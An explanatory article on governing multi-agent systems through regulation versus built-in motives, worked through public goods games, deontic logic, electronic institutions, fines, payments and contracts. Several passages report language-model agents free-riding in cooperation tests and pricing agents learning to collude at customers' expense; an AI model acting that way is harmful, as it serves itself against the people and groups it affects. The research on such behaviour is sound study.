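# Self-interest and collective welfare in multi-agent systems: regulating agents from outside or motivating them from within

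## What is the conflict between self-interest and collective welfare, and what are the two ways to resolve it?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment, so each one's actions affect the others. An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, used a simulation in which six "firebosses" each protect one region of a park, command a few bulldozers and can ask to borrow more from one another. Newer systems include pricing programs that compete in online marketplaces, and language-model agents, in which a large language model makes the decisions.

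Conflict arises when the agents' goals diverge. A fireboss that counts only the land lost in its own region will borrow bulldozers and never lend any. If all six reason this way, nobody lends, and one region can burn while bulldozers stand idle in the region beside it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the general pattern, in which each agent rationally pursues its own goal and the interaction harms the group. The same thing has long happened in human markets, for example when many users exhaust a resource they share.

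A designer who wants a better result can try to regulate agents from outside or motivate them from within. External regulation changes agents' options or the consequences of their actions without changing their objectives. Internal motivation makes the welfare of others, or respect for a rule, part of an agent's own objective. The two approaches can produce the same behaviour, but they require the designer to have different powers and they fail under different conditions.

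### A game with four agents

Game theory describes a situation by listing the agents, the actions open to each, and each agent's payoff for every combination of actions. An individual payoff is what an outcome is worth to one agent, before anyone adds a sanction, a payment or a concern for others. Social welfare measures how well the whole group does. Unless another measure is named, it means the sum of the individual payoffs, as in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011).

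In the public goods game, four agents each hold 10 tokens and decide at the same time how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the four agents share it equally, whether or not they contributed. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) had people in six rich countries play the game with these numbers.

Consider a single token. In the pot it becomes 1.6 tokens, of which each agent receives 0.4. Its owner has given up 1 and got back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. The other three have gained 0.4 each, or 1.2 together, so the group's total has risen by 0.6. In general:

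individual payoff = 10 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions)

Each agent ends with 16 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 10 if none contributes. The table shows what one agent earns when every agent either contributes all its tokens or keeps them all.

| Other agents contributing | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
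| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

In every row, an agent earns 6 more by keeping its tokens, so it doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. The agent that earns 22 in the bottom row is a free rider because it benefits from the others' contributions without contributing anything itself.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Any agent that contributes tokens could gain 0.6 for each one it kept instead, so the only equilibrium is for every agent to contribute nothing. The agents then hold 40 tokens in total, though they could have held 64.

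This makes the game a social dilemma, where each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Better reasoning does not resolve the dilemma, since an agent that understands the whole table still keeps its tokens. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is greater than 1, so that contributions increase the total, and smaller than the number of agents, so that each contributor gets back less than it contributes. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), for example, sets the same problem for ten language-model agents with a return of 0.3 per token.

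People in public goods experiments often contribute at first, but over time they move towards the theory's prediction that they will give nothing. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of twelve such experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment. In the final period, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. Language models can free ride from the start. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models from 2024 and 2025 play four dilemmas once each, including a three-player public goods game. The newer models almost always refused to cooperate, and even GPT-4o, the oldest, free rode about 80 percent of the time in the public goods game. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points, so the result is evidence that the models can find the dominant choice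 when they have a selfish goal. It doesn't show what they would do with a different goal.

### Two changes to the same decision

An agent loses 0.6 if it contributes its token. Regulating agents from outside and motivating them from within both work by giving the agent more reason to contribute.

If an authority charges an agent 0.9 for every token it withholds, contributing a token still costs 0.6 but avoids the charge, which leaves the agent 0.3 better off than withholding it. Any charge above 0.6 would make contributing the better choice. Paying the agent 0.9 for every token it contributes gives contributing the same advantage. An authority can also collect the tokens before the agents can decide. This is called regimentation, and it makes the forbidden action impossible instead of costly.

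Now suppose there is no authority, and the designer has built each agent to maximise its own payoff plus 0.75 times the payoffs of the other three, where 0.75 is the prosocial weight. A contributed token brings the others 1.2, which counts for 0.9 in the contributor's objective, so contributing again raises that objective by 0.3. Any weight above 0.5 would make contributing worthwhile here. Hogg and Jennings took their weighted sum from the economist John Harsanyi, who used it to describe how a person judges a situation from a moral point of view.

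In both versions, all four agents contribute everything, so nobody pays a charge and each ends with 16. An observer who sees only the contributions cannot tell the regulated group from the motivated one.

The same payoff formula can describe both regulation and internal motivation. Apt and Schäfer add a fraction of social welfare to every agent's payoff and show that the result can represent either altruistic agents or selfish agents in a game whose designer redistributes the total, which amounts to taxing every payoff at one rate and returning the proceeds in equal shares. Under regulation, the added term is a fact about the world that the agent takes into account and that someone has to maintain, whereas under internal motivation it is part of what the agent is trying to achieve.

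### Where the two come apart

Where that term is located starts to matter when the authority stops watching. A selfish agent that expects no charge again loses 0.6 for each token it contributes, so it keeps them all. An agent with a prosocial weight of 0.75 continues to contribute because its calculation hasn't changed.

Fehr and Gächter saw something close to the first case in people. Their groups of four had the same return of 0.4 per token, and each member had 20 tokens. For ten periods, members could pay to reduce one another's earnings, and contributions held at around 12 tokens among participants who met new partners every period. When the experimenters removed the option to punish, contributions dropped at once and fell below 2 tokens within eight periods. Lost deterrence probably explains only part of this fall. Many people cooperate if others do, and these participants had reason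 to stop once they expected free riding. Kovacs and colleagues found that 82 percent of their participants would contribute more if the others' average rose.

An institution's charge stops applying to an agent that moves to another marketplace. The agent keeps the weight it gives to others' welfare, but this may work less well after the move because the agent has to know what its new neighbours value. Hogg and Jennings's fireboss agents could only estimate one another's utility from past dealings. Hogg and Jennings judged the method feasible for tens of agents, but thought it would in most cases require too much computation for hundreds or thousands.

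A selfish newcomer reverses the advantage. If it joins three regulated agents, it faces the same charge of 0.9 and contributes like everyone else, whatever its goal. If it joins three agents with a prosocial weight, it keeps its tokens and earns 22 while they earn 12. They keep contributing because, in this game, the benefit of a token to others does not depend on what the others do. With two selfish agents and two motivated ones, the contributors earn 8 each, less than the 10 they would have had if nobody contributed. The group's total is still higher than it would be without their contributions (52 against 40), but the free riders receive more than the entire gain.

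*CoopEval* gives a reason to expect such newcomers. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users switch to whichever model earns more. Without an outside mechanism, the more cooperative models died out, and average payoffs fell from 7 percent to 2 percent of the way from the universal-defection payoff to the full-cooperation payoff. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports a direct test in a repeated two-player dilemma. Over five rounds, persistently defecting agents lowered cooperation and average payoffs for all three language models. The cooperation rate includes the defectors' own moves, which account for some of the fall.

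### Who controls what

A regulator needs to observe what each agent does and to have power over something the agent's goal depends on, but it does not need to know the agent's reasons or inner workings. A designer of motives needs access to the agent's objective, training or instructions. If the motive takes hold, the designer does not need to monitor every later decision.

An organisation that builds and runs all the agents has both kinds of access and can choose freely. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance and contrast it with federated governance and open environments. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under a common set of rules, as in a marketplace. Each can shape the motives of its own agents but cannot inspect the design or running state of anyone else's. Open environments have no central authority, and shared standards are voluntary.

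Well before language models, Artikis (2010), in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, described systems as "open" when their agents come from parties with competing interests and nobody else can access the agents' internal states. These agents may break the rules by accident or on purpose, so a designer has to specify what they are permitted and obliged to do instead of counting on their good behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues make the same case about language models. Prompts and training that encourage cooperation work only if users and model makers are willing to apply them, whereas an outside mechanism can also work on agents that seek only their own gain.

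That argument favours regulation only where a regulator has real power, which is less certain with software than with people. Reid and colleagues point out that agent identities are short-lived. Threats such as dismissal or legal liability do not deter an agent that may not exist tomorrow, so a sanction has to reach the person or company behind it. *Governance by Design* (2026) favours motivating agents from within. It proposes an internet-wide society of agents that relies mainly on dispositions formed before release, with monitoring and correction by the agents' owners as a backstop. The proposal depends on tools that read an agent's motivational state directly. Such tools would remove much of the difficulty, but only if competing companies opened their agents to them, and organisations do not give each other that access today.

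### Which welfare?

Both remedies aim to improve social welfare, so both depend on how the designer measures it. Designers usually add up the agents' payoffs. This assumes that a unit of payoff means the same for every agent, which holds for tokens and for hectares of burnt forest but is much less obvious for agents that serve different owners with different aims. A sum also doesn't reflect how the payoffs are distributed. A designer might instead judge an outcome by its worst-off agent, or multiply the payoffs, which gives a token more weight when it goes to an agent that has little. In the four-agent game, full contribution is best under all three measures, but they rank the steps toward it differently.

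| Agents contributing all 10 | Sum of payoffs | Payoff of the worst-off | Product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 46 | 4 | 10,976 |
| 2 | 52 | 8 | 20,736 |
| 3 | 58 | 12 | 38,016 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 65,536 |

If an authority can monitor only one of the four agents, forcing that agent to contribute raises the total from 40 to 46 but cuts the agent's own payoff from 10 to 4. Enforcement is then an improvement by the sum but harmful by the standard of the worst-off, and the authority would have to reach three agents before it helped by that second standard. Contracts between agents raise a similar problem. Tewolde and colleagues note that some forms of contract rule out every outcome with a lower total than necessary, yet can leave the total very unequally shared.

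The measure affects motivated agents just as much. An agent that gives the others' payoffs a weight of 0.75 contributes whatever the others do. If it instead adds twice the payoff of the worst-off agent to its own, its choice depends on whether anyone else contributes. When at least one other agent does, contributing its own 10 tokens raises the lowest payoff by 4, which counts as 8 and outweighs the agent's own loss of 6. When no one else does, contributing would make the agent itself the worst-off, so it keeps its tokens. Four such agents can therefore settle on either full contribution or none.

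A designer must also decide whether to subtract the cost of the remedy when measuring welfare. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) defines welfare as the total payoff of the population minus what the institution spends on incentives. The four agents together earn 24 tokens more when they all contribute fully than when none of them contributes, so by this definition an incentive scheme that costs more than 24 tokens leaves the group worse off than no scheme.

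## How do obligations and institutions govern agents whose motives are unknown?

A regulator that cannot observe agents' goals has to write rules about their behaviour. These rules, called norms, state what an agent must, may or must not do under given conditions. Before software can apply a norm, the designer has to spell out everything a human reader would fill in from common sense, including what happens when an agent breaks the norm.

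### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published the first workable system in 1951. It needs only one basic operator, O, for "it is obligatory that". An act is forbidden if refraining from it is obligatory, and permissible if refraining is not obligatory.

Standard deontic logic rules out conflicting duties, but it doesn't assume that agents fulfill their duties. O(contribute), which means that contributing is obligatory, can be true while an agent keeps its tokens, so the logic can describe a violation.

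Penalties are harder to express. Suppose an agent ought to contribute, and ought to pay a charge if it withholds. We can write the penalty as O(if withhold, then pay). However, "if withhold, then X" is true for any X when the agent contributes, so the duty to contribute already implies O(if withhold, then X), even when X is "collect a reward".

The alternative, "if withhold, then O(pay)", produces contradictory duties once an agent withholds. Only an agent that has withheld can pay a charge for withholding. In the standard logic, a duty extends to whatever it logically requires, so the agent would have a duty to withhold, which contradicts its duty to contribute. A common repair is a two-place operator, O(pay / withhold), which means that paying is obligatory given that the agent has withheld. This has difficulties of its own, but it separates the duty to contribute from the penalty for withholding.

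### The parts of a rule

Formats for writing down real rules also separate the obligation from the penalty. Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, divided a rule into the people it applies to, the "must", "may" or "must not", the action, the conditions, and an "or else". They used "norm" more narrowly than computer scientists do, for a statement with no "or else". A statement that also lacks a "must", "may" or "must not" is a shared strategy, such as a habit of passing on the right.

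*IG Parser* (Frantz, 2025) describes software for a later version of the grammar. This version adds the objects of the action and separates the conditions that trigger a rule from the limits on how to carry it out. The "or else" becomes a complete second statement with its own actor. The table encodes a rule for the public goods game, with the charge of 0.9 per withheld token.

| Part | Duty | Or else |
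|---|---|---|
| Who | each agent | the authority |
| Modality | must | must |
| Action | contribute | charge |
| Direct object | all 10 tokens | 0.9 tokens per token withheld |
| Indirect object | the pot | the agent |
| Trigger | when a round opens | if the agent has withheld tokens |
| Limit | before the pot is shared | before the next round opens |

In Frantz's notation, a letter code marks each part and braces enclose a nested statement:

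`A(agent) D(must) I(contribute) Bdir(all 10 tokens) to Bind(pot) Cac(when a round opens) Cex(before the pot is shared) O{A(authority) D(must) I(charge) Bdir(0.9 tokens per token withheld) to Bind(agent) Cac{if A(agent) I(withholds) Bdir(tokens)} Cex(before the next round opens)}`

Nothing here depends on what the agent wants, but the encoding exposes two gaps. The authority has a duty to charge but faces no consequence if it fails to. "Contribute" also needs a definition, because the software has access only to messages and account balances. *Governing Governance* (2017) uses the philosopher John Searle's idea of a "counts-as" rule, such as the rule that a piece of printed paper counts as money. In the game, a transfer to the pot's account before the deadline might count as contributing. An agent that reversed its transfer after contributions were counted would then satisfy the definition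 but defeat its purpose.

### Removing conflicts in advance

Some norms need no penalty because they remove the actions that cause conflict, and every agent is better off if all comply. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, considered mobile robots that share a building but have different programmers. A single programmer in charge of every robot would have to foresee all their interactions and reprogram them whenever a new one joined. If the robots negotiated every near-collision, they might spend nearly all their time negotiating. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a "social law", such as keeping to the right, that each programmer obeys and can expect the others to obey.

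In their model, a constraint pairs an action with a description of the states in which an agent must not take it, and a social law is a set of constraints. The designer also chooses focal states, the situations that agents may need to move between, such as a robot's possible destinations. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A ban on all movement would prevent collisions, but it wouldn't be useful because no robot could reach its destination.

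Shoham and Tennenholtz devised several traffic laws for robots on an n-by-n grid of squares. The simplest sends every robot round a single loop through all the squares. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but a robot may have to travel about n² steps to reach an adjacent square. A better law lays one-way streets over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first. It requires that the robots can sense their immediate neighbours and are few relative to the size of the grid. A trip that would take a lone robot t steps then takes about t + 2n, so on a large grid a trip of n steps takes about three times as long. Each robot still chooses where to go and in what order.

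Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, which means a computer can check a proposed law quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They proved this by translating a standard logic puzzle into the design of a law. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause becomes a step the agent has to take, and the action that stands for "x is true" works only if the law forbids the action that stands for "x is false". A method that always found a useful law quickly could therefore be used to solve the puzzle quickly too.

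Finding a useful law is still hard when each state allows only a limited number of moves. It becomes tractable if there are also only a few focal states, and the plans between them are short and always pass through the same states. If the designer drops any one of these extra conditions, the problem is NP-complete again. It is also tractable when an agent's state divides into components, such as location and arm position, that each depend on only a few laws. A slow search may be acceptable, since the designer needs to run it only once, before the system starts. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) proposed choosing a useful law with as few constraints as possible, which leaves agents the most room to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

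All of this assumes that the agents obey. The assumption is reasonable for a law that requires robots to keep right, since a robot that drives on the left among others that keep right is likely to crash. But in the public goods game, an agent gains 6 tokens by breaking a law that requires it to contribute. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer.

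### An institution that checks every message

The AMELI system makes agents follow the rules by placing software between them, so that they never communicate directly. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with a market. An agent enters as a trader and goes to a meeting room, where a trade manager matches traders interested in the same goods. The agent then moves to a trading room and takes the role of buyer or seller.

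The designer specifies each room, or "scene", as a diagram of states. For every state, the diagram shows which roles may send which messages to whom, and which state comes next. The designer can add conditions, such as that a buyer may accept only the lowest offer. If nobody sends a valid message in time, a timeout can move the scene to its next state.

The institution assigns each agent a "governor", a program through which all the agent's messages pass. A buyer that wants to bid sends the bid to its governor, which forwards it to the program managing the scene. The scene manager checks that the current state allows the bid and that any conditions are met. If the bid is valid, the manager updates the state and sends the bid on through the recipients' governors. Otherwise nobody else receives it, and the buyer's governor reports the failure. In an example from Esteva and colleagues, the scene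 manager rejects a bid from a buyer called BIGWire for 0 units at 18 euros.

The governor also tracks obligations. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor records a duty to pay and deletes it once the buyer has paid. None of these checks requires access to the agent's code or goals. The agent can have any design and be written in any programming language, as long as it can open a channel to its governor.

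A filter of this kind can block a message but cannot make an agent send one. If the public goods game ran on such a system and "contribute 10" were the only valid message, a selfish agent could stay silent. The designer could prevent this by requiring agents to deposit their tokens on entry and automatically contributing for any agent that hasn't done so before a timeout. The institution would then need to control the tokens as well as the conversation.

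### Prevention or punishment

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, class AMELI as full regimentation, which makes it impossible for agents to violate the norms. Under enforcement, agents can break a norm, and the institution detects the violation and reacts. Regimentation requires the designer to control every route to the forbidden action and to know all the permissible moves in advance. Enforcement requires less control but more norms. In the paper's example, a transplant organisation must not use racial data when it allocates organs. Enforcing that ban takes one norm requiring inspectors to make random checks and another requiring a fine for any hospital that breaks it.

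Inspectors can neglect their duties too, so someone has to check the inspectors, and so on. The chain ends only at a level where violations are impossible or go unpunished, as with the rulings of a supreme court. Grossi and colleagues thought that one level of enforcement would be enough for software, because the institution's designer also programs the enforcers. The designer could, for example, encode the authority's duty to charge as an automatic deduction. They noted that the assumption would fail if institutions hired outside agents as enforcers.

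The choice also affects how agents behave under the same rules. A chess program that accepts only legal moves makes cheating impossible. If a flawless referee watches instead, a player can make an illegal move on purpose, perhaps to distract the opponent, and accept the penalty. With a fallible referee, the player might get away with it. Playing fair reveals something about a player's motives, and so gives the opponent some reason for trust, only when the player could have cheated.

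Preventing every violation can also do more harm than the violations would. A postal service could ensure that it never delivers damaged goods by making the courier wait while the recipient opens each parcel, but Grossi and colleagues point out that this would slow every delivery. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) object that most systems of this kind constrain behaviour directly and so severely limit the agents' autonomy.

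Another reason to leave violations possible is that the norm may be wrong. Suppose the multiplier in the public goods game falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Agents forced to contribute all 10 of their tokens now end each round with 8, until someone rewrites the rule. Under enforcement, an agent can hold back, and the authority can waive the charge and look into the reason. This argument is weak where a single violation would do irreparable harm. Grossi and colleagues expect most institutions to regiment a few norms and enforce the rest.

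### When the authority sees only part of what happens

Enforcing an obligation depends on detecting who broke it. Suppose four agents must each put 10 tokens into a pot, and the authority can see only the total. If it finds 30 tokens instead of 40, one agent may have kept all 10 of its tokens, or two may have kept 5 each. If the authority fines all four equally, it punishes agents that contributed everything.

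If the authority inspected one agent at random each round, it would identify some of the free riders. But a selfish agent would expect to pay only a quarter of the 0.9 charge, about 0.23 per token, less than the 0.6 it gains by withholding. To deter such agents, the authority would have to inspect more often or charge more. It could also invite agents to report one another, but it would then have to verify the reports, which Grossi and colleagues think requires something like a tribunal.

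Monitors also flag lawful actions. If a monitor catches 90 percent of violations but flags 10 percent of lawful actions, and 5 percent of all actions are violations, then out of 1,000 actions it correctly flags 45 and wrongly flags 95. About two thirds of the automatic penalties therefore fall on agents that obeyed. False alarms also weaken deterrence. An agent that complies already faces a 10 percent chance of a penalty, so breaking the norm raises that chance by 80 percentage points rather than 90.

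A designer can instead base the norm on something easier to observe. For example, a marketplace that can't detect a secret agreement between pricing agents could set a maximum price. That would limit the harm from collusion, but the agents could still collude on prices below the maximum.

### Norms that emerge among agents

A designer may not know enough about the agents to choose a norm in advance, or the agents may keep changing. Shoham and Tennenholtz asked whether agents in such cases could converge on a social law through trial and error. For example, robots that meet in a corridor pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. If 60 percent of them keep right, a robot that keeps right passes safely in about 60 percent of its meetings, and one that keeps left in about 40 percent. Robots that repeat what has worked will switch to the side the majority started on, in this case the right,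 until almost all of them keep to it.

The public goods game has no such tipping point. An agent always earns more by keeping its money than by contributing it, so agents that learn only from their own earnings gradually contribute less. A norm of contributing can emerge if agents react to one another in ways that change those earnings. Fehr and Gächter's participants did this when they paid to punish one another, with no authority directing them.

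Newcomers can read the text of a designed norm, whereas they have to infer an emergent norm from what others do. A designed norm also has an author who can answer for it, while an emergent norm may serve only the agents that developed it. For example, pricing agents may learn not to undercut one another, which benefits them at their customers' expense. But an emergent norm can also fit local conditions that no designer knew about. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, it may begin as a shared strategy, which a designer can turn into a rule by adding a "must" and an "or else". Adding these does not determine whether agents come to follow the rule for its own sake.

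### Revising a norm, and who may do it

When agents keep breaking a norm, the penalty may be too small or the monitoring too weak, but the norm may also be impossible to follow. An agent that joins the public goods game with only 4 tokens cannot contribute 10, however large the penalty. The designer only has to change the direct object in the encoded rule from "all 10 tokens" to "all its tokens". Full compliance can also hide a failure. If the multiplier fell to 0.8 and nobody could withhold tokens, every agent would comply and the group would lose a fifth of what it contributed.

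To change the rules in AMELI, the designer loads a new specification, which the same governors and scene managers apply without new programming. Whoever controls the specification therefore decides whether to change the rules.

According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, long-lasting human institutions tend to let most of the people affected by the rules help change them, and to make monitors at least partly accountable to the resource users. These principles come from settings such as fisheries and irrigation systems, where people often depend on the same resource for years, whereas software agents may have no such lasting stake.

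Even selfish agents can have reason to vote for a rule that binds them. In the public goods game, each agent earns 16 if all must contribute and 10 if none has to, so all four would vote for the obligation. Whether the obligation lasts can depend on how many votes a change requires. If two agents could decide who has to contribute, they would exempt themselves and earn 18 each, leaving the other two with 8 each. If a change requires three votes, no three agents can all earn more than 16 by changing who contributes. For example, if three agents exempted themselves, they would earn only 14 each because only one agent would still contribute.

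That protection disappears if the three can also vote to take the fourth agent's tokens, so some changes have to be off limits to any majority. It also fails if each agent has a vote and one company can start as many agents as it likes. Giving the votes to the agents' owners would prevent this, if the institution can identify them.

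## How large must a sanction or payment be, and what does it cost?

A selfish agent obeys a rule when obeying pays at least as well as breaking it. Suppose an authority detects a violation with probability p and then imposes a penalty F. An agent that cares only about its average payoff complies if

p × F ≥ gain from the violation

In the four-agent public goods game, an agent gains 0.6 for each token it withholds, so the fine per token must exceed 0.6 if the authority catches every violation and 1.2 if it catches half of them. At exactly these values, the agent is indifferent.

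The fine should also rise with the size of the violation. If the authority catches half of all violations and charges a flat 12 for any shortfall, an agent faces the same expected fine of 6 whether it keeps one token or all ten, so the fine does not deter an agent that keeps one from keeping the rest.

### The cost of detection

Full cooperation adds 24 tokens, or 6 per agent, so enforcement has to cost less than that. A higher fine saves money because it lets the authority inspect less often. The table assumes that an inspection costs 4 tokens and always reveals what the agent contributed.

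| Chance of inspection | Smallest fine for keeping all 10 tokens | Average cost of inspections per round | Left of the 24 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 50% | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 30% | 20 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| 25% | 24 | 4 | 20 |

A free rider among three contributors can't pay the 24-token fine in the last row, because it holds only 22 tokens. Even if the authority takes all 22, it must catch the free rider at least 27 percent of the time to deter free riding.

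The limit is tighter when nobody contributes. An agent that keeps its tokens then holds only 10. With a 50 percent chance of losing them all, it averages 5, which is still better than the 4 it would earn as the only contributor. The scheme in the second row can therefore keep four agents contributing but cannot get them to start. The authority could solve this by requiring each agent to pay a deposit before the game, large enough to cover the fine when added to the agent's tokens.

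### Paying for compliance

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, consider an outside party that cannot change the rules, forbid actions or take money from the agents. It can only promise payments that depend on what the agents do, and the agents trust it to pay. The only assumption about the agents' reasoning is that they avoid any action that another action dominates.

The designer picks a target outcome z and wants each agent's part in it to be dominant. The lowest possible cost is

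k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [ Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ) ]

Here Uᵢ is agent i's payoff, zᵢ is its part in the target, z₋ᵢ is what the others do in the target, and x is any action agent i could take. The designer calculates the most each agent could gain by deviating while everyone else follows the target, then adds up these gains. The sum excludes payments promised for other outcomes because those outcomes never happen.

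The prisoner's dilemma is a two-agent social dilemma. These are one agent's payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

When both agents cooperate, either could gain 1 by defecting, so the designer must pay at least 2 in total to remove that incentive. The designer promises each agent 1 if both cooperate, and 1.1 to an agent that cooperates alone. Cooperating then earns the same as defecting if the other agent cooperates (2), and more if the other defects (0.1 instead of 0). Both agents therefore cooperate, and the designer pays 2 and never has to pay the 1.1.

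When the target is already a Nash equilibrium, the formula gives a cost of zero. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents choose between a fast service worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and either service is worth half as much to each agent if they share it. The designer promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. This makes the fast service dominant for the first agent and the slow one dominant for the second, so they choose different services and the designer owes nothing.

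In the public goods game, however, each agent could gain 6 tokens by deviating from full contribution, so the designer must pay 24 tokens in rewards every round. A reward scheme costs the most when every agent complies. A fine of just over 6 tokens with certain detection produces the same behaviour, and nobody ever pays it because only agents who break the rule are fined.

The 24 tokens equal what full cooperation adds only because the multiplier is 1.6. With a multiplier of 2, the payments would total 20 tokens and cooperation would add 40. With a multiplier of 1.2, they would total 28 and cooperation would add 8. The payments go to the agents, so they are not a loss to society, but an outside party that gains nothing from the agents' cooperation has no reason to make them.

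### Contracts between agents

Agents can also supply the incentives themselves. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. One agent proposes a set of transfers that depend on the agents' actions and the state of their environment. The transfers change the agents' rewards only if every agent accepts, and each agent remains free to choose its actions. The transfers add up to zero, so no reward has to come from outside the group.

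Their example is the same prisoner's dilemma with 2 subtracted from every payoff. Suppose the two agents agree that a defector pays the other 1.5. Using the payoffs above, without the subtraction, a lone defector now earns 0.5 instead of 2, and the agent it exploited earns 0.5 instead of −1. If both defect, the payments cancel. Cooperation is now dominant, since an agent that cooperates earns 1 instead of 0.5 if the other cooperates, and 0.5 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both agents accept the contract because each earns 1 with it and would earn 0 without it.

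Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, if the agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total payoff. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The proof relies on the self-interest of the agent that proposes the contract. The other agents will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than they would be without one, so the proposer can keep the rest and does best by making the total as large as possible.

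By the same argument, the result can be very unequal. In the public goods game, the proposer could offer a contract that makes all four agents contribute and charges the other three 6 tokens each for signing. They would end with 10 each, the same as without a contract, and the proposer would end with 34. Capping the transfers would limit the inequality but could prevent some efficient contracts. Letting several agents propose contracts isn't a reliable remedy either, because an agent can use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting the next one. The total payoff may then fall short of the maximum.

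Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight learning agents in five games. In one game, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but they earn nothing directly for cleaning it. The contract made the other agents pay a cleaner for each piece of waste removed. A standard learning algorithm did well with contracts in the simpler games but struggled in Cleanup with four or eight agents. The researchers then had agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this method did at least as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents for their joint benefit, except in a two-agent game with so many apples that there was hardly a dilemma.

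These agents couldn't break a contract, because the software adjusted their rewards automatically. In a marketplace, someone has to observe the actions and collect the transfers, so the deterrence condition applies again. The researchers also designed each type of contract by hand and let the agents bargain only over one number, such as the payment per piece of waste. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, describes later research in which a separate "principal" learns what to pay other agents over a long task, and research that adapts contracts to meet fairness constraints. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiate their own contracts.

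### Punishment by peers

Where no authority or contract exists, agents may punish one another. Suppose three agents contribute all their tokens and earn 12 each, while a free rider earns 22, which is 6 more than it would earn by contributing. If each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target, one contributor could cancel that gain by spending 2. If the free rider then starts contributing, the other three each earn 4 more per round, although only one of them paid for the punishment.

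Each contributor would therefore prefer that another did the punishing. An agent that contributes but leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, express its advantage in a formula for a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma:

punisher's payoff = plain cooperator's payoff − (cost of punishing × share of defectors)

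A punisher earns less than a plain cooperator whenever defectors exist. Once the defectors are gone, the two earn the same, so plain cooperators can gradually replace the punishers, and defectors can then return unpunished. Fehr and Gächter's participants punished anyway, which suggests that people have motives the formula leaves out, but a designer of selfish software agents cannot count on them.

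Peer punishment is also wasteful, because the punisher pays, the target loses and nobody receives anything. In the example above, the group's total drops from 58 to 50 tokens in the round of the punishment. If the free rider reforms, the total rises to 64 in later rounds, which recovers the 8 tokens within two rounds. If the free rider doesn't reform, or a new one arrives every round, the group is better off without punishment.

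An institution can remove the second-order problem by paying the enforcers. Nguyen and colleagues modelled plain cooperators, defectors, cooperators that punish defectors and cooperators that reward other cooperators. Institutional payments to the punishers and rewarders substantially raised both cooperation and welfare, while payments to plain cooperators had little effect. Among institutional penalties, only those on defectors worked consistently. An institution might also penalise agents that punish or reward others because it regards them as vigilantes or bribers, but these penalties reduced cooperation and welfare.

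### More cooperation can mean less welfare

A designer who measures success by the rate of cooperation will tend to choose strong punishments. Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, examined what happens when costs are counted too. They modelled 50 agents that played the same prisoner's dilemma, tended to copy others that earned more, and occasionally switched strategy at random.

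In one version, some cooperators could pay 1 to punish a defector or reward another cooperator. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward but less welfare. When the same payment bought a harsher punishment, cooperation rose but welfare usually fell.

In another version, an institution provided the incentives, and the researchers subtracted what it spent. Rewards and punishments of equal strength produced the same level of cooperation, but a reward could leave the population better off than if everyone defected, even when agents received only 0.7 units for each unit the institution spent. A punishment had to take more than 2 units from defectors for each unit spent to do the same.

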